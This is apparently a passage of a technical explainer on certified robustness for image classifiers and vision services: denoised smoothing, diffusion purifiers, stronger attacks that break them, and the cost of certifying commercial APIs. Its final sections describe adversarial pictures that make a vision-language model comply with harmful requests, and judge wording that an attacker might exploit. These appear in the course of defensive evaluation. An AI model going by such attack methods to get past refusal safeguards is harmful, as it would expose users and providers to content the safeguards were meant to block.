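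A mismatch in subject matter may be a greater obstacle. In these experiments, the diffusion model was trained on the same collection of photographs that the classifier had to label. A hospital could not expect a model trained on everyday photographs to restore a microscope slide correctly, because it would fill in missing detail with whatever is common in those photographs. The hospital could train a diffusion model on its own unlabelled slides if it had enough of them.

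A more general model might reduce this problem. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) adapts a text-to-image generator to a new task, using a few images made by the generator itself, and places it in front of CLIP. The paper reports better certified robustness on several tasks than earlier methods achieved with the full training data. The approach still depends on the generator having learned what the relevant objects look like.

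### Denoiser, classifier or training data

The increase from 33% to 71% on ImageNet doesn't measure the diffusion model's contribution, because the classifiers also differed. Salman and colleagues got 33% with a ResNet-50, while Carlini and colleagues got 71% with BEiT-large, a much stronger classifier and the only one they tested on ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 results allow a better comparison.

| System on CIFAR-10 | Additional training pictures | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 |
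|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser, ResNet-110 | None | 56% | 41% |
| Diffusion model, WideResNet | None | 70.6% | 55.7% |
| Diffusion model, vision transformer | ImageNet-21k, for the classifier | 76.7% | 63.0% |

About a third of the 22-point improvement at radius 0.5 came with the switch from the WideResNet to the vision transformer, which had a different design and used more data. The other two-thirds came without more images. Most of that gain is probably due to the diffusion model, but the WideResNet may also have been a better classifier than the ResNet-110.

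Carlini and colleagues also compared diffusion models trained on different ranges of noise, keeping the vision transformer fixed. With a model trained only at σ = 0.5, the classifier labeled 60.1% of images correctly at that noise level. Training at three noise levels raised this to 68.1%, and training on the full range used for image generation raised it to 72.3%. Diffusion models evidently work well partly because training on other noise levels helps even when the defender uses only one. The single-level model also did very poorly at other noise levels, with 14.5% accuracy at σ = 0.25.

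Training a denoiser without a classifier is no advantage if the denoiser is weak. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attempt by Kyungmin Lee that used an earlier diffusion model and reached 42% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, about the same as the guided denoiser. They attribute the modest result to the quality of the diffusion models then available.

For a hidden target, a denoiser trained from queries is the more relevant comparison. The U-Net in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* reached 42.90% at radius 0.5 after billions of queries, while the diffusion model reached 55.7% without any training queries. The classifiers again differed (a ResNet-110 and a WideResNet, respectively), so the 13-point difference is not all due to the denoiser.

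### Purification without a certificate

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which removes an attacker's perturbation with a diffusion model. DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image, gradually denoises it and passes the single cleaned image to the classifier. Because it doesn't take a vote over multiple predictions, it provides no robustness certificate.

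The added noise is meant to drown out the attack. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures never move further apart as noise increases. With enough noise they become nearly the same, and a denoiser that works on noisy clean pictures should also work on noisy attacked ones. But the noise hides the original content too. Their bound on the error shows the conflict:

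‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γC₂

Here x̂ is the cleaned picture, x is the original, δ is the attacker's perturbation, γ grows with the amount of noise, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The bound holds with high probability. Its last two terms grow with the noise, and the first never shrinks. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that the bound can't show that the method removes a perturbation completely.

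Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with several classifiers, using AutoAttack and gradients computed through the denoising process.

| Images and attack size | Classifier | Unattacked images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 73.6% | 43.2% |

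The three ImageNet classifiers scored within four points of one another, although one has a very different design. Each score under attack comes from only 512 images and varied by one or two points between runs, so the order of the three means little.

### Stronger attacks on diffusion purifiers

Later evaluations found much less robustness. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the original 2022 tests measured 71.3% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255. The attack in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) lowered this to 51.1%, and Li and colleagues lowered it to 45.8%. The original tests overstated DiffPure's robustness because their attacks used poorer gradients or too few attempts to cope with the denoiser's randomness. Doubling the attack effort did not reduce accuracy further, which suggests that 46% is close to the limit for this type of attack.

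BPDA had given an even more inflated figure, 81.4%, because it treats the denoiser as if it left the image unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that this assumption is nearly true for blurring filters and JPEG compression, but that diffusion models change even clean images considerably, so BPDA follows the wrong gradient.

Randomness explains part of the early success. Nie and colleagues measured 70.6% accuracy with random denoising steps but only 39.9% with deterministic ones. In Li and colleagues' stronger test, the figures were 45.8% and 41.2%. The two teams used different classifiers, but most of the apparent benefit of random steps seems to have come from disrupting weaker attacks.

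*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) goes further and argues that these models cannot remove adversarial perturbations. In its tests, the attacker knew the random choices in advance. Wang and colleagues reach a milder conclusion. Using maps of how denoisers respond to small changes, they found that denoisers usually weaken a perturbation by smoothing it and seldom restore the original response.

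DiffBreak, an attack Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes smooth changes that still look natural to people. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure, with a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. DiffBreak doesn't obey the usual L2 or L-infinity limits, so this result can't be compared directly with the 46%. It also doesn't contradict Carlini and colleagues' certificates, which cover only perturbations smaller than the certified radius. *TARO* also proposes a rival defense, which creates an incentive to choose a test that the older methods fail.

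Attackers with less access did far worse. Li and colleagues tried three attacks that only query the system and one that reuses perturbations computed on the bare classifier. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of size 8/255, DiffPure kept accuracy above 90% against all four. Without a defense, the query attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to between 1% and 7%. These attackers may be more realistic for a service that hides its weights and its denoiser, but the denoiser is not secret if it is a public diffusion model.

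### A purifier fine-tuned with one classifier

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a diffusion model to remove attacks. Ordinary diffusion training asks the network to predict the added noise ε. Their method, ADBM, starts from an attacked picture and uses the loss

L = E ‖ε + c_t ε_a − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε_a is the attacker's perturbation, ε_θ is the network's prediction, x_t is the noisy picture with part of the attack still in it, and c_t is a weight that falls to zero as t does. The network therefore learns to subtract some of the attack along with the noise.

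Training uses a frozen classifier to generate attacks designed to make that classifier mislabel the denoised picture. The loss does not include the classifier, so the classifier influences the denoiser less directly than it does with the logit-guided or stability losses.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned one denoiser with attacks on a WideResNet-70-16, then put it in front of two other CIFAR-10 classifiers. They compared it with plain DiffPure and with denoisers fine-tuned for each target. They averaged accuracy over adaptive attacks with three kinds of size limit.

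| Target | DiffPure, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with WideResNet-70-16 | Fine-tuned with the target | Retained share of the fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 48.8% | 52.9% | 53.1% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 39.5% | 43.2% | 45.1% | 66% |

Almost all of the benefit from fine-tuning carried over to the smaller WideResNet, and about two-thirds carried over to the vision transformer. As with Dou and colleagues' fine-tuned denoiser, these shares count only what fine-tuning added. The shares would be about 99.6% and 96% if the baseline were no denoiser, assuming that the attacks reduce both classifiers to 0% accuracy without one, as they did the WideResNet-70-16.

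The shares are rough estimates because the fine-tuning gains are only 4.3 and 5.6 points. Li and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results, from samples of 512 images, varied by about two points between runs. A difference of that size could change the 66% share to 30% or 100%.

The choice of target classifier mattered more than the choice of fine-tuning. With plain DiffPure, the vision transformer scored 9.3 points below the WideResNet, although neither classifier was used to train the denoiser. The transformer was trained only on CIFAR-10 and labelled just 90.6% of clean images correctly, so its score reflects a weak classifier as well as any mismatch with the denoiser.

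### Whether guidance still adds accuracy

Training a diffusion denoiser with a classifier still makes it perform better under adaptive attack. Li and colleagues' full method raised average accuracy with the WideResNet-70-16 from 49.1% to 53.5%. When they made the training attacks without the classifier, accuracy was 50.1%, so most of the gain depended on the classifier.

Guidance has produced larger gains with other denoisers. Fine-tuning by Lin et al. added 13 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning by Dou et al. added 11.5. Li et al. note that Lin et al. considered their own method ineffective for diffusion models.

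Comparing the final accuracies is risky because Lin and colleagues used AutoAttack on a system that adds random noise and masks. AutoAttack may be too weak for such systems. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of a faster version of DiffPure as 62.7% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under their own attack at the same size limit.

For certification, the quality of the general denoiser has so far mattered more than guidance. On CIFAR-10, the unguided diffusion model's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was about 15 points higher than that of Salman and colleagues' guided denoiser. Fine-tuning the WideResNet on denoised images added another eight points. Guidance might recover some of those eight points without changing the classifier, by training the diffusion model to avoid the kinds of blur that the classifier handles badly. EDM gives a similar benefit without guidance, and its output would also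 suit other classifiers, but it needs more computation per image.

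## Running a shared denoiser in front of a commercial vision service

Customers of a commercial vision service can send it pictures and read the labels but never see the model. In 2020, Salman and colleagues tried denoised smoothing on four such services: Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon Web Services and Clarifai. They trained the denoisers without using any of the services, but certified accuracy was still higher with a denoiser than without one. The test was too small to measure the benefit precisely.

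### The 2020 test

*Black-box Smoothing* (2020), an early version of their paper, describes the test, which used 100 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet. The researchers made 100 noisy copies of each (σ = 0.25), denoised the copies, sent them to the service and counted the top label in each reply as a vote. They compared smoothing with no denoiser, with a denoiser trained only on pixel error, and with denoisers trained using ResNet surrogates. They also ran tests at σ = 0.12 and, on Azure, compared 100 copies with 1,000.

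Smoothing worked better with either kind of denoiser than without one, and surrogate training matched or beat pixel training. The surrogates sorted pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while each service used its own set of labels, so a surrogate apparently doesn't need to share the target's labels.

Salman and colleagues knew neither the services' designs nor their training data. They also had no denoiser trained against the services for comparison, so it is unknown how much of such a denoiser's gain the shared one keeps. They called the work "only a starting point" and named stronger guarantees for unknown classifiers as a next step.

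With 100 photographs, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points. Comparisons between denoisers are somewhat more precise because the denoisers were tested on the same photographs, but small differences could still be due to chance. For example, one denoiser might certify ten photographs that the other misses, while the other certifies five that the first misses. Two equally good denoisers would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. The evidence that surrogate training matches or beats pixel training is therefore weaker than the evidence that a denoiser helps.

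### What counted as a correct answer

ImageNet gives each photograph one correct label, but a vision service can return almost any word. For a photograph that ImageNet labels "African elephant", a service might return "elephant", "mammal" or "grass".

Microsoft's released code for the test doesn't use ImageNet's labels. It sends each clean photograph to the service once, without a denoiser, and records the first label returned as the "true" class. It then smooths and certifies the denoised system, and counts the result as correct if the winning label is exactly the same word.

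The test therefore measured whether a service's label stayed the same under noise, regardless of whether it was correct. If a service labeled a clean image of an elephant as a rhinoceros and kept that label under noise, the program would count this as a correct certificate. The service results can't be compared directly with the ImageNet results for ResNet-50, where the prediction had to match ImageNet's label.

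Exact matching can also make a service look less robust than it is. If "elephant" and "mammal" have nearly equal scores, a little leftover noise may swap their order, and the program will count the swap as a change of class. Broad labels can make a service look more robust than it is, because a top label of "animal" can stay the same even if an attacker has made the elephant look like a rhinoceros. So a higher robustness score for one service wouldn't show that its model was more robust than another's.

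When the service returns no labels, the Microsoft program records the class "None", so a photograph that gets no labels both clean and with added noise would count as certified and correct.

A defender can avoid most of these problems by grouping labels before the vote. A hospital or a shop usually cares about only a few categories. The defender could count "elephant", "African elephant" and "Indian elephant" as one class, or only check whether "elephant" appears anywhere in the reply. The theorem covers both options, because any fixed rule applied to the service's reply is the last step of the classifier.

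### How much 100 copies can prove

The limit that even a unanimous vote places on the radius follows from a short calculation. A label with true probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. If the allowed error is α, the defender can rule out only values of p for which pⁿ is below α, so the lower bound is

pA = α^(1/n)

With α = 0.001 and 100 copies, pA is 0.933 and its inverse normal value is 1.50, so the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × 1.50, or about 0.38.

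The table shows this limit for other numbers of copies, and the radius when 90% of the copies agree. All the figures come from the certified radius formula and the exact binomial bound in the released code.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound if all agree | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
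| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The four-service test used 100 copies, too few to certify anything at radius 0.5. At σ = 0.12, the largest radius it could certify was 0.18. A curve that falls to zero at these radii reflects the number of copies and does not necessarily mean that the service lacked robustness there.

The program also abstains more often when it uses fewer copies. To certify any radius, it needs at least 66 of 100 copies to agree, or 550 of 1,000.

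Extra copies raise the radius most when the vote is nearly unanimous. If 90% of copies agree, going from 1,000 to 10,000 copies raises the radius by only 0.03, at about ten times the price. A defender could take 1,000 votes first and buy more only for pictures where almost all agree, but the error allowance must then cover both stages. Allowing 0.0005 for each stage would keep the total at 0.001.

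### The price and delay of a certificate

A certificate needs two batches of copies, one to pick the winning label and another to estimate its probability. The instructions for the code, *Certify online Vision API* (Hadi Salman, 2020), use 20 copies for the first batch and 100 for the second, a total of 120 queries. The program's default settings are 100 and 1,000.

The table uses the same AWS and Google Cloud price lists as the training estimates, without volume discounts. The last column assumes Azure's standard limit of 20 queries per second and leaves out network delay.

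| Task | Queries | Cost at AWS prices | Cost at Google Cloud prices | Time at 20 queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 1 | $0.001 | $0.0015 | A single call |
| Smoothed prediction, 100 copies | 100 | $0.10 | $0.15 | 5 seconds |
| Certificate, 100 copies | 120 | $0.12 | $0.18 | 6 seconds |
| Certificate, 1,000 copies | 1,100 | $1.10 | $1.65 | 55 seconds |
| Certificate, 10,000 copies | 10,100 | $10.10 | $15.15 | 8.4 minutes |

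Repeating the four-service test on a useful scale would not cost much. Certifying 1,000 photographs with 1,000 copies each would take 1.1 million queries per service and denoiser, or about $1,100 at AWS prices. The larger test would cut the margin of error from ten points to three and raise the largest provable radius to 0.62.

The denoiser adds little to the cost. Salman and colleagues' training times for denoisers trained on pixel error on ImageNet imply a speed of about 50 images per second per GPU, including backpropagation, which isn't needed after training. At that speed, one GPU would clean 10,100 copies in about 200 seconds, well before the service had answered them all. At $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost about 17 cents, compared with $10 for the queries. A large diffusion denoiser would take much longer per copy and could be slower than the service.

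### Predictions without certificates

Most users of a vision service want labels, and getting the smoothed system's label takes far fewer queries than certifying it. The smoothed classifier has a true radius for every picture, whether or not anyone measures it. So a defender who takes 100 votes and returns the winner gets nearly all of the protection but can't state the radius for that picture.

The number of votes still matters under attack. In the earlier example at σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.2 could cut the winning label's share of the vote from 90% to 68%. A majority vote would still return the original label about 97% of the time with 21 copies and more than 99.9% of the time with 101. For perturbations whose length is close to the certified radius, no practical number of copies makes the vote reliable.

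The released code handles the two tasks separately. Its prediction routine returns the label with the most votes, without testing how close the vote was. Cohen and colleagues' original prediction procedure tests this and abstains when the lead is too small. A defender who uses the released routine would benefit from adding that test.

A company could certify a sample of its own pictures once, to learn how robust the system usually is, and then run smoothed predictions every day without certifying them. Even then, a company with a million pictures a month would pay AWS about $38,000 after discounts for 100 votes on each picture, compared with $1,000 for ordinary labels. It would also need almost 39 queries per second around the clock, nearly twice Azure's standard limit. Smoothing every picture makes sense only where a mistake would do serious harm, such as in checking identity documents.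 Elsewhere, a company might smooth only the pictures it has reason to distrust.

Another weakness of certifying each incoming picture is that the defender sees the picture only after any attack, so the certificate describes the neighbourhood of the picture received. If the certified radius is 0.5 and the attacker's change was smaller than 0.5, the original picture would have received the same label. But an attacker willing to make a larger change can try to build a picture that gets the wrong label with a large radius, so a large radius does not show that a picture is genuine.

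### Silent model updates

Providers sometimes replace their models, and customers may not notice. The denoiser can stay in place after an update because it still removes the same noise. But the old certificates no longer apply to the service, as with any change of classifier.

Suppose a label had a guaranteed 99% of the vote at σ = 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.58. If the new model gives it only 80%, the true radius may be as small as 0.21. The new model might also be better, making the old radius too cautious. The stored certificate would not reveal either change, so only a new vote can show which has happened.

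Microsoft lists several changes to Azure's image models since the 2020 test. It introduced an improved tagging model in April 2021 and integrated a new foundation model, Florence, in March 2023. In version 3.2 of the service, image analysis requests use the latest model by default. Customers can choose a particular model with the "model-version" setting, and each successful reply identifies the model that produced it.

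A defender who uses such a service should fix the model version where possible and store it with each certificate. Every reply that contributes votes to a certificate should come from the same version. At 20 queries per second, a single certificate with 10,000 copies takes a few minutes, so an update is unlikely to interrupt it. Certifying 1,000 pictures with that many copies each would take almost six days, making an update partway through more likely.

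If a service doesn't report its version, the defender can watch for changes by sending the same 200 denoised pictures every day, which costs 20 cents a day at AWS prices. If the service normally gives identical replies to identical pictures, a change in labels or scores suggests an update. Scores are more useful than labels because a new model can shift every score without changing many top labels. Even if the replies stay the same, an update may have changed how the service handles other kinds of pictures.

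Salman and colleagues published their certification logs and code that recomputes certificates from the saved replies without contacting the services. Other researchers can use the logs to check the 2020 results or try a stricter error limit, but certifying the current models requires new votes because the logs contain no information about those models.

### What happens to a picture after the defender sends it

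A service may resize or compress a picture before passing it to its model. The certificate remains valid because these steps come after the noise is added, as does resizing after a diffusion denoiser, but they may change the votes and so reduce the radius.

The 2020 code clips noisy pixel values to between 0 and 1 before denoising, then saves the denoised picture as a PNG file. Clipping changes the noise slightly, especially in very dark or very bright areas, and the training losses described by Salman and colleagues don't include it. A denoiser might do a little better if it were trained with the same clipping.

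Size limits may force the defender to change a picture before adding the noise, and the radius then applies to the changed picture. Pictures sent to Azure must be smaller than 4 megabytes and larger than 50 by 50 pixels. An uncompressed colour picture reaches 4 megabytes at about 1.3 million pixels, so a detailed phone photograph may need shrinking or stronger compression.

Some services give different answers to the same picture. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers random classifiers as long as each reply is an independent draw and its probabilities depend only on the picture. A provider that sends a fixed 10% of requests to a trial model would meet these conditions. If the share rises during the day, or if the service changes its answers because it detects a run of similar pictures, the votes no longer come from one fixed classifier.

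The defender can resend a request that fails because of a rate limit, since the failure has nothing to do with the noise in that copy. A content filter, however, may reject some noisy copies and accept others. If the defender dropped the rejected copies, the remaining noise would no longer have the normal distribution that the proof requires. Counting each rejection as a vote for a separate class keeps the certificate valid.

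Large-scale certification may also conflict with a provider's terms of use or trigger its abuse controls, because thousands of slightly different versions of one picture look much like a query attack or an attempt to copy the model. A customer would be wise to get the provider's agreement before starting.

### The four services since 2020

The 2020 code may no longer work with Azure because it calls version 2.1 of the service, which Microsoft's *Updates Archives* (2023) lists for retirement on 13 September 2026. Version 3.2 was to remain available, so a researcher could probably repeat the experiment by changing the address and checking the format of the replies.

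That option is also temporary, because Microsoft plans to retire the whole Image Analysis service on 25 September 2028 and says that calls will fail after that date. Until then, Microsoft will support existing customers. For general image analysis, it suggests switching to GPT models, which answer in free text, or to Azure Content Understanding, a managed service that also uses generative models.

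Google Cloud and AWS were still selling label detection when they published the prices used above. It is unclear whether Clarifai still offers the general model that the 2020 code called.

The denoisers are still usable because Salman and colleagues released the weights. A defender could put one in front of any current service that accepts pictures and certify the combination with new votes. But a majority vote needs classes, and Microsoft's suggested replacements return sentences instead of a list of labels.

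### Turning sentences into votes

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written prompt and replies in text. If each different sentence counted as a class, almost every reply would be its own class and none would have a majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding a judge, usually another language model, that sorts the replies into classes.

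The paper describes three cases. For content moderation, the judge labels each reply harmful or harmless. For a robot with a fixed set of commands, such as "gripper-open" or "base-stop", the commands are already classes, so the judge only corrects typing errors. For open questions, the judge groups replies that mean the same thing. It compares each new reply with the stored ones, then adds a vote to the matching group or starts a new group if none matches. The system returns the group with the most votes.

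The noise is added only to the picture, and the prompt stays fixed. A certificate for the prompt "What animal is this?" therefore doesn't cover "Describe this picture", and it doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the prompt.

Grouping open answers is the least settled of these methods. Suppose the replies include "a dog on a beach", "a dog outdoors" and "an animal outdoors". The judge might match the first to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. The size of the winning group could then depend on which reply came first. A defender can avoid this by asking the model to choose from a short list, or by defining the groups before the vote.

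The number of calls also grows. A harmful-or-harmless vote with 1,000 copies takes 1,000 replies and 1,000 judgments. Sorting 1,000 open-ended replies into up to ten groups could take almost 10,000 comparisons, which the defender must pay for if the judge is also a commercial model.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Seferis and colleagues also worked out how the judge's errors affect the certificate. Let q be the lower bound on the share of replies that the judge puts in the winning class, and let ε be the judge's error rate. With two classes and ε below one half, the lower bound on the true share is

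p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

For q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.944. At σ = 0.5, this raises the radius from 0.64 to 0.80. The correction raises the bound because random mistakes bring a large majority closer to one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know ε can use q, as long as q is above one half.

This conclusion depends on the judge making mistakes in both directions at the same rate. It fails for a judge that never labels a harmless reply harmful but labels 40% of harmful replies harmless. If 30% of a model's replies are harmless, that judge will pass those and 40% of the rest, or 58% in total. The system would then certify "harmless" although 70% of the replies were harmful. The judge's overall error rate would be only 28%, which is below one half. An attacker who can influence the text of the replies might also look for wording that the judge tends to pass.

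The defender can avoid the assumption by claiming less for the certificate. If the defender treats the model and a fixed judge as one classifier, the theorem guarantees that a small change to the picture can't alter the judge's majority verdict. The defender can then use human-labelled replies to test separately whether the verdict is right.

A smaller flaw is that Seferis and colleagues use the same votes to pick the winning class and to estimate its probability, which slightly inflates the estimate. With two classes, the chance of an overstated radius could be up to twice the stated 0.001. Using a separate first batch of 20 or 100 copies to pick the winner would fix this cheaply.

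### Certified refusals

Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model with public weights, with Gemma 2 as the judge. They took harmful written requests from a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, who had altered pictures to make a model comply with such requests. For each request, they added noise of σ = 0.5 to a picture and measured how much the picture could change with the majority verdict still certified to stay the same.

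On average, 100 copies gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and about half of the radius from 10,000. Seferis and colleagues had predicted a similar loss. They estimate that n copies give a fraction

1 − 1.64z/√n

of the radius that unlimited copies would give, where z is 3.29 for an error limit of 0.001. The formula assumes that nearly all inputs have a winning share of at least 70%. It gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000.

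The measured ratios are also close to those for unanimous votes in the table of sampling limits, where 0.38 is 61% of 0.62 and 47% of 0.80. LLaVA therefore probably gave the same verdict on almost every noisy copy for many of the requests. At least one request failed to certify because most of the replies were harmful even without an attack, and smoothing can't make a model refuse a request it usually complies with.

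Using 80 to 100 copies gave about 10% less certified accuracy than using 1,000. On four A100 GPUs, a batch of up to about 50 copies took around 1.6 seconds, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Adding copies up to about 50 took almost no extra time because the GPUs could process them together. Seferis and colleagues warn that this may not hold for a commercial service, which already fills its batches with requests from many users. The customer would pay for every copy in any case.

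The experiment used no denoiser, although ordinary classifiers had done poorly under noise. Heavy noise does little damage to this task because LLaVA could recognize a request for instructions on robbing a bank from the prompt alone, and the picture might be unrelated. A denoiser should matter more for a question about what a road sign shows, which is much more like ordinary classification.

Adding a shared denoiser would require no new theory. Pixel-trained and diffusion denoisers would be the easiest to try, since neither needs a surrogate model that outputs text. The main uncertainty is whether blurred or partly invented detail would mislead a model that reads small print or counts objects. These tasks depend more on fine detail than single-label classification does.

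Even a successful certificate would cover only small changes to the picture. With 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5, no certified L2 radius can exceed 1.6, while a change of 16/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 picture has an L2 length of about 24. An attacker could compute a change of that size on an open model and try it on a closed one, and the certificate would not cover it.
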